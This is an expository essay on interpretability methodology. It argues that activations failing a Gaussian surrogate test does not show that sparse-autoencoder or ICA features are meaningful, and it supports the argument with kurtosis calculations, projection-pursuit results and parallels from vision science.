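# Why rejecting a Gaussian null does not show that learned features are meaningful

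## What a Gaussian null tests and what "meaningful" can claim

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation. Much of their work is looking for features, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that correspond to something a person could describe, such as the past tense or a legal citation. The usual methods need no labels and return an answer on any data, even noise, so researchers need a control. One control is to replace the real internal numbers with Gaussian random numbers that have the same averages and correlations, and run the method again. The method usually does much better on the real numbers than on the random ones. How much this difference shows depends on what else could have produced it.

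### Activations and their statistics

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Many studies take their activations from there. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still often used in experiments, the residual stream has 768 coordinates. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, ran ordinary text through this model and two newer ones and kept the vectors at a million randomly chosen tokens. Each layer therefore gives a cloud of a million points in a space of at least several hundred dimensions.

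The simplest description of such a cloud gives its mean and covariance. The mean $\mu$ is its centre. The covariance $\Sigma$ is a square table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of $(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution, but other distributions can share the same mean and covariance and still differ from one another.

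One common measure of such differences is excess kurtosis. Pick a direction $v$, project every activation onto it to get a single number $z = v^\top x$, and compute

$$\mathrm{kurt}(z)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(z-\bar z)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(z-\bar z)^2]\right)^2}-3 .$$

Subtracting 3 makes the excess kurtosis of a Gaussian zero. Excess kurtosis is large for quantities that usually stay near their mean but occasionally land many standard deviations away. For example, a switch that is on for one token in a hundred has an excess kurtosis of about 95. A non-Gaussian variable can also have zero excess kurtosis. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives the example of a variable that equals $a$ or $-a$ with probability one sixth each and is otherwise zero. Its excess kurtosis is exactly zero, but it takes only three values, so it is not Gaussian. A test that relies on kurtosis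 alone can therefore miss a departure from Gaussianity.

### How SAEs and ICA find directions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret individually than researchers once hoped. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that interpretability work now uses the word "feature" for several objects, including neurons, directions in activation space and nodes in a circuit. The two methods that matter most for the Gaussian null both return directions.

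A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a long list of directions. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, the objective is

$$\min_{M,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|x-\textstyle\sum_i c_i f_i\big\|^2+\alpha\sum_i c_i\Big],\qquad c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),$$

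where the directions $f_i$ are the rows of $M$, each of length one, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for every unit of coefficient, which pushes most coefficients to zero. A latent is one unit of the SAE: its direction $f_i$ together with the inputs that make $c_i$ positive. The full list of directions is the dictionary. Newer SAEs usually learn separate matrices for reading the activation and for rebuilding it, and their dictionaries can be very long. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, worked with 32,768 latents for a model whose residual stream has 512 coordinates.

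Independent component analysis (ICA) is older and returns at most one direction per dimension. It starts by whitening the data, that is, by applying a linear map after which all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. Among the whitened vectors $z$ it then looks for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. With kurtosis as the yardstick, it solves

$$\max_{\|w\|=1}\ \big|\mathrm{kurt}(w^\top z)\big| ,$$

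and continues with further directions at right angles to those it has found. (Practical software often swaps kurtosis for a smoother measure.) The justification is a theorem about mixtures. Suppose the whitened data are a rotated mixture of independent sources, at least one of which has non-zero kurtosis. Then, Forré shows, the maximum lies exactly on a source whose kurtosis is largest in size, because any blend of sources is closer to Gaussian than its most extreme ingredient.

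Neither method can single out a direction in whitened Gaussian data, because rotating the data does not change their distribution. Every projection has zero excess kurtosis, so the ICA objective has the same value in every direction.

Suppose we rotate all the directions in an SAE's dictionary by the same rotation $Q$. On data rotated by $Q$, the new SAE computes the same coefficients and makes errors of the same size as the original SAE did on the original data. Rotating whitened Gaussian data does not change its distribution, so the two SAEs have the same expected loss. Training still returns one dictionary, but its orientation depends on the random starting weights and the particular sample. Without whitening, a dictionary's rotated copies no longer all have the same expected loss, because high-variance directions matter more to the reconstruction error. This is one reason to give the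 artificial data in a control the same covariance as the real data.

### The Gaussian surrogate test

Surrogates are artificial data that a researcher draws from a null hypothesis and puts through the same analysis as the real data. The practice developed in research on time series such as heartbeats and brain recordings, and *Surrogate time series*, by Schreiber and Schmitz, reviews it at length. In their formulation, the null hypothesis is that means, variances and correlations capture all the structure in the data. For activations, this becomes the Gaussian null, the hypothesis that the activations are draws from a multivariate normal distribution whose mean and covariance match those observed.

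1. Choose a statistic, for instance the median excess kurtosis along the directions found, or the reconstruction error of an SAE at a fixed number of active latents.
2. Estimate the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the real activations.
3. Factor the covariance as $\hat\Sigma = LL^\top$ (the Cholesky factorisation) and compute surrogates $\tilde x=\hat\mu+Lu$, where $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Draw as many as there are real activations.
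4. Run the same feature finder with the same settings on the real activations and on each surrogate set.
5. Compare the statistic. With 19 surrogate sets and the real one, the chance that the real set comes out most extreme by luck is one in twenty, which gives a one-sided test at the 95% level.

A two-sided test at 95% needs 39 surrogate sets, and a one-sided test at 99% needs 99. Schreiber and Schmitz prefer ranking the real data's statistic among those of the surrogates to counting standard deviations, because many such statistics are not normally distributed. They also warn that tuning the statistic on the real data makes the comparison unfair. This applies to SAEs because people normally tune the sparsity penalty and dictionary size on real activations, so reusing those settings on the surrogates favors the real data.

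A statistic measured on the real data must be compared with its value on the Gaussian surrogates, not with an ideal such as zero. An SAE produces sparse latents even from Gaussian data, because the ReLU and the penalty force most coefficients to zero whatever the input. Sparse latents are therefore not evidence of anything until their sparsity has been compared with that of latents on the surrogates.

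The same ingredients can be used to test a different hypothesis. Enkhbayar estimated the covariance of 512 SAE latents over 4,096 film-review sentences and used a Cholesky factor to draw Gaussian stand-ins for them, called knockoffs. A latent counted as a discovery if it helped predict a sentence's sentiment clearly more than its own knockoff did, and 129 latents passed at a target of 10% false discoveries. Passing means that a latent is associated with the sentiment label. It doesn't show whether the latents are Gaussian. The procedure models them as Gaussian even though they are never negative and often zero, so the accuracy of the 10% figure depends on how good that approximation is.

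### From "not Gaussian" to "meaningful"

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) reason from a Gaussian comparison in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They decomposed the token embeddings of several language models (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) into sparse sums of learned directions, and scored the result with a measure that roughly counts how many directions each vector needs. Every model scored far lower than a standard Gaussian did. They write that one would expect this if embeddings really were sparse sums of feature vectors.

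The paper's Gaussian had equal variance in every direction instead of the embeddings' own covariance, so part of the gap between them could come from correlations alone. Its separate checks on synthetic data were better, and showed that the measure can tell sparse sums apart from a heavy-tailed cloud with no special directions. The paper also examines the tokens associated with particular directions. It splits the embedding of "season" into parts that it labels as television shows, times of the year and lengths of time. Unlike the Gaussian comparison, these tokens are evidence about whether the directions correspond to concepts.

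Written out, the tempting inference runs like this:

- **Premise 1.** If the activations were Gaussian with this mean and covariance, the feature finder would score about as well on them as on the surrogates.
- **Premise 2.** It scores far better on the real activations.
- **Conclusion A.** The activations are not Gaussian with this mean and covariance.
- **Conclusion B.** The features it found are meaningful.

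Conclusion A follows, up to the test's error rate. Conclusion B also requires that only meaningful features make activations non-Gaussian, and nobody has tested that premise by drawing surrogates. There is reason to believe the converse, that a network representing concepts as rarely active directions will tend to have non-Gaussian activations. But inferring meaningful features from non-Gaussian activations on that basis is affirming the consequent. Schreiber and Schmitz criticize the same mistake in their own field, where researchers found nonlinearity in a signal and concluded that it was chaotic. They write that "deterministic chaos does imply nonlinearity, but not vice versa."

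Rejection removes one distribution from consideration and leaves every other one standing, whether or not it has concepts in it. Bayes' rule puts a size on the problem. Let $R$ be the rejection, $C$ the hypothesis that concepts make the activations non-Gaussian, and $N$ the hypothesis that something else does. Then

$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(N\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid N)}\cdot\frac{P(C)}{P(N)} .$$

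With a million activations, the test will detect even slight departures from a Gaussian, so $P(R\mid C)$ and $P(R\mid N)$ are both close to one. Their ratio is then also close to one, so rejecting the null barely changes the odds of concepts against everything else. Changing those odds requires a null model that includes the rival explanation.

Sometimes we know that the null is false before we run the test. Schreiber and Schmitz give the example of hormone concentrations, which cannot be Gaussian because they cannot be negative. We would still know this if the test failed to reject the null, and we learn nothing new if it does reject, though it is tempting to read the rejection as a deeper finding. The same is true of activations recorded just after a ReLU, which also cannot be negative.

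The test is still useful, because correlations alone can produce impressive-looking results. They determine the principal components of the data and can pull an SAE's dictionary towards directions of high variance, and a sufficiently flexible feature finder will find something in any finite sample. Rejecting the null rules out the explanation that the mean and the correlations, together with sampling luck, produced the score. If a method scored no better on real activations than on surrogates, that statistic would give no evidence that the method had found anything more, though the statistic might simply be too weak to detect a real difference.

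### Three claims inside "meaningful"

"Meaningful" is harder to define than "Gaussian", partly because definitions of a feature tend to combine several claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, requires a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Each of these claims needs its own experiment, and the definition omits a third claim, about where the feature came from.

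The **concept claim** is that a feature tracks something people can state, on text not used to write the description. The standard measure is the auto-interpretability score. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five latents that Cunningham and colleagues list for an early layer of one model scored between −0.11 and 0.57. One of them, described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", scored 0.55.

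The **learning claim** is that a feature exists because of training, not just because of the input or the network's architecture. A good description of the feature is not evidence for this claim. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which simple classifiers read castling rights from the activations of a randomly initialised copy of a chess-playing transformer, with a score of 0.89 out of 1. The copy had learned no chess, but castling rights correlate with the move number and with the way people write down games, both of which are visible in the input. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes that automatic descriptions can also sound plausible in random settings, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found that partly random dictionaries score almost as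 well as fully trained ones.

The **use claim** is that the network's own computation depends on the feature. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which two people go somewhere, one gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. An SAE yielded latents that responded strongly to individual names. Removing them weakened the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, against an average preference of 3.73. But the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly with fifteen of them removed at once, and removing a more selective latent tended to matter less. The fifteen accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the names may well have survived in the rest, but selectivity was still a poor guide to how much the model depended on a latent.

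One of these claims can hold while another fails. For example, a network may depend heavily on a direction that nobody can describe, so the use claim holds but the concept claim fails. Shi and colleagues similarly note that a feature can meet one of their six levels of evidence without meeting those below it. Their levels run from "some decoder can read this property" to a full account of the computation, and none requires evidence that training produced the feature.

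A latent can be strongly non-Gaussian and match a concept even if training did not create it and the network does not use it. Suppose an SAE on the third layer of a language model has a latent that is active only on semicolons. The description "semicolons" predicts the latent perfectly on new text, so the concept claim holds. The learning claim fails because a semicolon latent also appears when a new SAE is trained on the same network with fresh random weights. Even an untrained transformer assigns each token a fixed random vector and carries it along the residual stream, so all semicolons share a component. Suppose also that subtracting the latent's contribution from the original network's third layer changes no predictions, since no later layer depends on that direction. Then the use claim fails too. If semicolons make up one token in a hundred and nothing else varies along the latent's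 direction, the activations projected onto it still have an excess kurtosis of about 95, compared with roughly zero for Gaussian surrogates.

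## Theory: distributions without concepts that fail the Gaussian test

Data can fail the Gaussian test without coming from a trained network, and in some cases without coming from text at all. For simple distributions, we can work out the excess kurtosis with a few lines of algebra and see how large a value ordinary causes produce. Some produce nearly as much as a switch that is on for one token in a hundred, which has an excess kurtosis of 95.

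### Gaussian noise after a ReLU

Take a standard normal number $u$ and pass it through a ReLU, so that $y=\max(0,u)$. Half of the draws become zero and the rest keep their value. The first four moments of $y$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[y]=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[y^2]=\tfrac12,\qquad \mathbb{E}[y^3]=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[y^4]=\tfrac32 .$$

The second and fourth are half of the values for $u$ itself, because the ReLU wipes out one half of a symmetric distribution. Around the mean, they give a variance of 0.3408, a third moment of 0.3265 and a fourth moment of 0.6282. The skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a Gaussian, is the third moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation. So

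$$\mathrm{skew}(y)=\frac{0.3265}{0.3408^{3/2}}\approx 1.64,\qquad \mathrm{kurt}(y)=\frac{0.6282}{0.3408^{2}}-3\approx 2.41 .$$

For $n$ samples from a Gaussian, the measured excess kurtosis varies around zero with a standard error of about $\sqrt{24/n}$. With 10,000 samples the standard error is 0.049, so the excess kurtosis of rectified noise is about 49 standard errors from zero. With only 400 samples, it would still be about ten standard errors away.

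A single ReLU's output is clearly not Gaussian, but this is much harder to detect after a network mixes the outputs of many ReLUs. Suppose a layer has 768 ReLUs that receive independent noise, and we whiten their outputs and rotate them at random. A direction with weights $w_i$ on the original ReLUs, where $\sum_i w_i^2 = 1$, has an excess kurtosis of $2.41\sum_i w_i^4$. For a randomly chosen direction this averages about 0.009, which is less than two standard errors even with a million samples.

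ICA can still undo the mixing. The theorem about mixtures that Forré gives implies that the maximum of ICA's objective lies on one of the independent sources, which here are the individual ReLUs. With enough data, ICA would return all 768 of them, each with an excess kurtosis of 2.41, and it would return the same ones on a fresh sample. Someone who saw only these directions might take them for features, and checking whether they reproduce would not reveal the mistake. The directions reflect something real about the network, the location of its ReLUs, but they correspond to no concept because the inputs were noise.

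Unlike the ReLUs in this example, those in a real layer are not independent, because they share their inputs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) passed Gaussian vectors through a small network with random weights and found that its outputs were also fairly sparse.

### Gaussian vectors of unequal length

Now give each token a Gaussian vector and stretch it by a random factor that has nothing to do with its direction. In symbols, $x=s\,g$, where $g$ is Gaussian with mean zero and $s$ is a positive random number independent of $g$. This is an elliptical distribution, which means that its surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids, as they are for a Gaussian. Projecting $x$ onto a direction $v$ gives $z=s\,(v^\top g)$. The second factor is normal with some variance $\sigma^2$ and so has a fourth moment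 of $3\sigma^4$. Hence

$$\mathrm{kurt}(z)=\frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[s^4]\,\sigma^4}{\left(\mathbb{E}[s^2]\,\sigma^2\right)^2}-3=3\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^4]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]^2}-1\right).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ cancels, so the excess kurtosis is the same in every direction. Suppose 1% of tokens are stretched by a factor of ten and the rest keep their length. Then $\mathbb{E}[s^2]=0.99+0.01\cdot 100=1.99$ and $\mathbb{E}[s^4]=0.99+0.01\cdot 10{,}000=100.99$, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 73.5.

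Much milder variation in $s$ is enough to reject the Gaussian null. If $s$ follows a log-normal distribution with a spread of about 20%, the excess kurtosis is 0.52, which is more than ten standard errors from zero with 10,000 samples. The formula shows that unequal stretching can only raise the excess kurtosis, because $\mathbb{E}[s^4]-\mathbb{E}[s^2]^2$ is the variance of $s^2$ and cannot be negative.

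Whitened Gaussian vectors in high dimensions have nearly the same length. In 768 dimensions that length is about $\sqrt{768}\approx 27.7$, and it typically varies by only 2.6%. The Gaussian null therefore requires nearly constant length, and real activations could violate this for mundane reasons, for example if length depended on a token's position in the text.

After whitening, the cloud $x=s\,g$ is rotationally symmetric, so ICA has no basis for preferring one direction over another. It still returns directions, each with an excess kurtosis of around 73.5. In a test that uses the median excess kurtosis along the directions found, these data would score far higher than their Gaussian surrogates. A second run on fresh data would show that the directions are arbitrary, because ICA would return different ones. With the ReLUs, it would return the same directions, so a second run would not reveal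 the problem.

The result also depends on the choice of statistic. Consider an SAE that has no bias terms and keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Multiplying an input by ten multiplies its coefficients and error by ten, so the error stays the same fraction of the input. Averaged over all tokens, the best such SAE leaves the same fraction of the variance unexplained as it would for Gaussian data with the same covariance. This score therefore cannot be used to detect a departure from Gaussian data that gives an excess kurtosis of 73.5.

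A researcher can also remove variation in length before testing by whitening the activations and dividing each one by its length. For the elliptical cloud, this reduces the excess kurtosis from 73.5 to $-6/(768+2)$, or about $-0.008$. Real activations are more complicated, because in some models a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, which makes certain directions special.

### Tokens with random embeddings

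Some tokens in text are much more common than others, which is another source of non-Gaussianity. Suppose a network only maps each token to a fixed random embedding, so that each activation is the embedding of the current token. Each embedding has 768 independent normal entries with variance $1/768$, so its length is close to one. Two different embeddings are nearly orthogonal, and their inner product has mean zero and variance $1/768$.

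Pick a token that makes up a fraction $p$ of the text and project all the activations onto its embedding. The result is roughly

$$z=b+\eta ,$$

where $b$ is one when the token occurs and zero otherwise (a Bernoulli variable), and $\eta$ is interference from the other embeddings, approximately normal with variance $1/768$. To combine the two, we can use the fourth cumulant, which is the fourth central moment minus three times the squared variance. Fourth cumulants of independent variables add up, and a normal variable's is zero. Dividing the sum by the squared variance gives

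$$\mathrm{kurt}(z)=\frac{p(1-p)\,\bigl(1-6p(1-p)\bigr)}{\left(p(1-p)+\tfrac{1}{768}\right)^2}.$$

For $p=0.01$ the numerator is 0.00931 and the denominator is $0.01120^2$, so the excess kurtosis is about 74. Without the interference it would be 95. (Strictly, there is no interference when the chosen token itself occurs, but correcting for this changes the result by less than one.) Other frequencies give quite different values:

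| Share of the text | Excess kurtosis along the token's embedding |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 74 |
| 0.1% | 188 |
| 0.01% | 51 |
| 0.001% | 6 |

Common tokens occur too often to produce heavy tails, and interference masks the rarest ones. With 768 dimensions, excess kurtosis peaks at about $768/4$, or 192, for a token with a frequency of about one in 768. With 4,096 dimensions, the interference would be weaker and the peak would be above 1,000. Ranking directions by excess kurtosis would therefore mostly reflect how often each token occurs and how many dimensions the network has.

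The calculation does not use token order, so shuffling the text into nonsense would not change these numbers. Gaussian surrogates, however, do not reproduce them. Their covariance matches that of the real data, so they also have nearly nine times as much variance along the embedding of the 1% token as along a typical direction. But they spread that variance over all tokens, whereas in the real data it comes from large jumps at a few tokens.

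As with the semicolon latent, the concept claim holds for these directions but the learning claim fails. Drawing a new random vector every time a token occurs removes the effect, because no token then has a fixed embedding. Heap and colleagues used this as a control.

### Searching Gaussian noise for non-Gaussian directions

Even when the data are exactly Gaussian, a search over directions can find projections that are not. This is easiest to see when there are fewer samples than dimensions. Let $X$ be a table whose $n$ rows are samples with $p$ coordinates each, and let $y$ be any list of $n$ numbers. If $p\ge n$, the equation $Xw=y$ has a solution, for instance $w=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$. Projected onto the direction of $w$, the samples take the values in $y$, up to a common scale. For example, given 500 samples of noise in 768 dimensions, we could pick any five and find a direction along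 which those five sit at one and the other 495 sit at zero.

*Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a two-dimensional version of this by Pires and Branco. When $p$ is at least $n-1$, any chosen pattern of points appears in some projection of the data onto a plane, up to stretching, shearing and shifting.

More samples make such freedom disappear, but slowly. Take $n$ samples of standard Gaussian noise and look along the direction that points straight at one of them. That sample lands about $\sqrt{p}$ from the centre, while all the others scatter around zero with variance one. The excess kurtosis measured along this direction is about

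$$\frac{3+p^2/n}{(1+p/n)^2}-3 .$$

On pure noise with 768 dimensions and 10,000 samples, a search that maximises kurtosis could find a direction with excess kurtosis of at least about 50. With a million samples the figure is still 0.58, about 120 times the standard error of $\sqrt{24/n}$ for a direction fixed in advance. That standard error doesn't apply here because the search uses the data to choose the direction.

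Särelä and Vigário (2003) found that ICA generates signals that consist of spikes when there are too few samples or too much noise, and they warned ICA users about this in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*. The simplest case is the direction that points at a single sample, because that sample has a large value along it and all the others have values near zero.

Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, worked out how the outcome depends on the ratio $p/n$ as both numbers grow. Projection pursuit is the general name for methods that search for interesting low-dimensional views of data, and ICA is closely related to it. They studied Gaussian data with no structure at all:

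- If $p/n$ grows without limit, some projection comes close to any distribution one cares to name.
- If $p/n$ settles at a positive number, the search can reach some non-Gaussian distributions but not others. Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, study which ones.
- If $p/n$ shrinks to zero, every projection becomes Gaussian.

A million activations with 768 coordinates have a ratio $p/n$ of 0.0008, which is close to the last case, but a kurtosis search can still find 0.58. The two results are compatible because Bickel and colleagues measure a projection by the share of samples that fall below each value, which one sample in a million hardly changes, while kurtosis raises that sample's distance from the mean to the fourth power. For the sample's effect on kurtosis to vanish, $n$ has to be much larger than $p^2$, here about 590,000, and not just much larger than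 $p$.

Smoother measures of non-Gaussianity react less to single samples, but no measure solves the problem when there are many more dimensions than samples. Searching fewer dimensions helps. With 10,000 samples, cutting the data from 768 dimensions to 100 lowers the value along a single sample from about 50 to 0.9. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) studies this remedy when a model of the data identifies dimensions that hold only Gaussian noise. Nobody has identified such dimensions for a language model's activations. Bickel and colleagues found that directions combining only a few of the original coordinates look Gaussian when $p/n$ approaches a positive constant, so a search limited to small groups of neurons is much less prone to false discoveries.

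Random directions behave differently from those a search returns. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions. *Refining Invariant Coordinate Selection via Local Projection Pursuit* (2021) states these conditions in terms of two independent draws $x$ and $x'$. As the dimension $p$ grows, $\|x\|^2/p$ must approach one and $x^\top x'/p$ must approach zero. The vectors must therefore have nearly equal lengths and be nearly perpendicular, but the theorem requires nothing else of the distribution. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions for a finite collection of vectors.

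For example, suppose each of 768 coordinates is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so that the data sit on the corners of a cube. This distribution is far from Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of $-2$ along each axis. But a random direction adds up small contributions from all the coordinates, and its excess kurtosis averages about $-0.008$. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) uses a result of this kind to explain why a Gaussian often fits data in one, two or three dimensions but rarely in many. The vectors in the earlier example have unequal lengths, which violates the first condition, so even random directions had an excess kurtosis of 73.5.

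Random directions are therefore a weak baseline for the directions that a method finds. Even in 10,000 samples of pure noise, a search can reach an excess kurtosis of 50, while random directions give values within about 0.1 of zero. Projecting the surrogates onto the directions found in the real data would also be unfair, because the search fitted those directions to chance patterns in the real sample. So the surrogate test has to rerun the whole search on each surrogate set, with the same number of samples, dimensions and restarts.

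A search can also miss a non-Gaussian direction that exists. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, hid one such direction in otherwise Gaussian data with $d$ dimensions and whitened the result. They proved that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of $d^4$ samples to find it from a random start. Efficient algorithms need at least about $d^2$ samples, while about $d$ are enough with unlimited computing. For 768 dimensions, $d^4$ is about 350 billion. Constant factors matter, and strongly non-Gaussian data can need far fewer samples. Still, if ICA finds no more non-Gaussian structure in a million real activations than in the surrogates, it may have missed structure that exists.

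### With enough data, every exact null fails

Even without these causes, a test with enough data would reject the Gaussian null, because nothing we measure is exactly Gaussian. For instance, a computer stores each coordinate of an activation with limited precision, so the coordinate can take only finitely many values.

The statistician Joseph Berkson made this argument in a 1938 paper, which the anthology *Everything Is Correlated* quotes at length. He predicted that if anyone fits a normal curve to around 200,000 real observations of any physical quantity, a chi-square test will reject the fit at any usual level of significance. He argued that if we know the result for a large sample in advance, running the test on a smaller one is useless and "no test at all". Liu and Han collected a million activations per layer, five times Berkson's figure. At that sample size, an excess kurtosis of 0.01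 in a direction fixed in advance is about two standard errors from zero.

The psychologist Paul Meehl extended the argument from data to theories. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), he thought that the hypothesis that two groups do not differ at all is practically always false in psychology. As evidence he described a survey of more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors. Its 45 variables included birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and 91% of the pairs of variables were significantly related.

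If some difference always exists, a theory with no merit that predicts only the direction of the difference has an even chance of being right. More data then make the theory easier to confirm, because researchers are more likely to detect whatever difference there is. In physics, a theory usually predicts a particular value, so more data narrow the range of results consistent with it. Meehl saw psychologists transfer their confidence that the null was false to the theory that had led them to test it.

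The Gaussian test for features is weaker than the psychology tests Meehl criticized. Both check only a directional prediction, in this case that real activations will have heavier tails than the surrogates or be easier to reconstruct from a few latents. But at least for kurtosis, the prediction has a better than even chance of succeeding without concepts, because ReLUs and common tokens usually raise kurtosis and unequal vector lengths can only raise it.

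One reply is to stop testing exact hypotheses. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, answered Meehl with the good-enough principle, under which researchers ask whether a value is close enough to the predicted one. For activations, that could mean ignoring any excess kurtosis below, say, one. This deals with Berkson's objection, because tiny departures no longer count. But the ReLU, the unequal lengths and the random embeddings would still fail the test, because their excess kurtosis in the examples was 2.41, 73.5 and 74, even though concepts did not cause it.

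*OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, recommends that researchers give up on null hypotheses nobody believes, build the best model they can, and replace it when the data show where it fails. For activations, researchers could first replace the Gaussian with a model that has the right distribution of lengths, then add token frequencies. Each rejection would then rule out an explanation that somebody might hold.

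Interpretability researchers could also predict specific values, as physicists do. Suppose someone thinks that a direction switches on for legal citations, which make up one token in a thousand. If the interference is as strong as in the random-embedding example, the excess kurtosis along that direction should be about 188. A measured value of 20 would count against the description, and more data would make the prediction harder to satisfy. A match would support the concept claim but not the learning claim, because a random embedding for an equally frequent token gives the same value.

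### Meaningful directions that look Gaussian

The examples so far have been non-Gaussian without containing a learned concept. A learned concept can also have a nearly Gaussian distribution. Suppose a language model processes descriptions of men and stores each man's height along one direction of its residual stream. Adult male height is close to normally distributed, so the excess kurtosis along this direction is close to zero. The direction could still track height accurately on new text, exist only because of training, and determine how the model answers questions about who is taller. It would then meet all three claims in "meaningful", but a search for non-Gaussian directions would miss it.

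ICA cannot separate two such quantities even in principle, because rotating whitened Gaussian data does not change their distribution. Let $s_1$ be height and $s_2$ an unrelated test score, both standardised, normal and independent. The mixtures $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$ are then also normal and independent, so ICA cannot determine which pair is the natural one, however much data it has. This is why ICA can identify the sources only if at most one of them is Gaussian, the standard condition stated in *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures* (2026). A single Gaussian source is not a problem because it is what remains after ICA has found the others.

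Meaningful quantities can also be nearly Gaussian because they combine many smaller ones. How favourable a film review is, for example, depends on many words and phrases. *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures* shows that the excess kurtosis of an even mixture of $R$ independent sources shrinks in proportion to $1/R$. If each source is a binary variable with an excess kurtosis of 95, an even mixture of 100 has an excess kurtosis of 0.95, and a mixture of 10,000 has 0.0095, which is hard to distinguish from zero with a million samples. If excess kurtosis were used to pick out interesting features, a review's overall verdict would therefore rank below any single word in it.

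Projection pursuit has long worked on the opposite assumption, that "Gaussianity is noise", a maxim that *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* traces to the statistician Peter Huber in 1985. Kawanabe et al. similarly model data as a non-Gaussian signal plus Gaussian noise, on the grounds that the information in high-dimensional data is essentially non-Gaussian in most applications. It is reasonable to look at non-Gaussian directions first, especially when searching for rare events such as legal citations. But a direction that represents height can rank last alongside one that contains only noise, because both have excess kurtosis close to zero.

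## Evidence from image filters, brain waves and motor cortex

Researchers in other fields met the same problem earlier. Vision scientists, physicists who study irregular signals and neuroscientists who record from motor cortex all compared their data with a simple random model, found a difference and disagreed about what it showed. In each field, someone pointed to a mundane cause that could produce much of the difference.

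### Heavy-tailed outputs from image filters

An image filter is a small grid of weights. Its output on a patch of an image is the weighted sum of the brightness values in that patch. Many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, behave roughly like filters that respond to an edge or a bar at one place and one angle. Several vision scientists, including Horace Barlow and David Field, proposed that these cells have such weights because the weights give sparse or heavy-tailed outputs on natural images. On this view, high kurtosis is a sign that a filter detects interesting structure.

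Contrast varies across a photograph, and this alone gives filter outputs heavy tails. A filter whose weights add up to zero does not respond to uniform brightness, so its outputs are small in clear sky and large in foliage, which has much more contrast. Even if the outputs are exactly Gaussian within each region, pooling them gives heavy tails, for the same reason that Gaussian vectors of unequal length do. If the outputs have a standard deviation of one in half of the image and three in the other half, their pooled excess kurtosis is 1.92.

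Vision researchers tested this explanation on natural images. For filters that ignore uniform brightness, variation in local variance alone predicted the distribution of outputs well, including its kurtosis. They then worked out which filters would have the highest kurtosis, and these looked little like real cells. Among filters with a bright centre and a dark surround, kurtosis was highest for those with the smallest possible size and nearly equal widths for centre and surround. Among oriented filters, it was always highest for vertical ones, whereas the visual cortex has cells for every angle. The difference between two neighbouring pixels had the highest kurtosis of all, but also the worst signal-to-noise ratio of any filter tested.

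Varying contrast can also explain why searching for high kurtosis favors small filters, whatever the image shows. A wide filter adds up regions with different contrast, so its output behaves like an even mixture of independent sources, and its excess kurtosis shrinks as the number of regions grows. A filter divided equally among four regions with independent contrasts would have an excess kurtosis of 0.48, compared with 1.92 for a filter within one region.

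This evidence doesn't rule out a sparse code in the brain, but it does mean that the code needs some constraint besides kurtosis. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field added one by training a whole set of image patterns together to reconstruct patches of natural photographs, with an objective much like that of a sparse autoencoder. The resulting patterns were small, oriented and limited to a band of spatial frequencies, like the preferred stimuli of cells in the primary visual cortex. The need to reconstruct the patch disfavors two-pixel differences, because it takes many of them to draw an edge that one oriented pattern covers.

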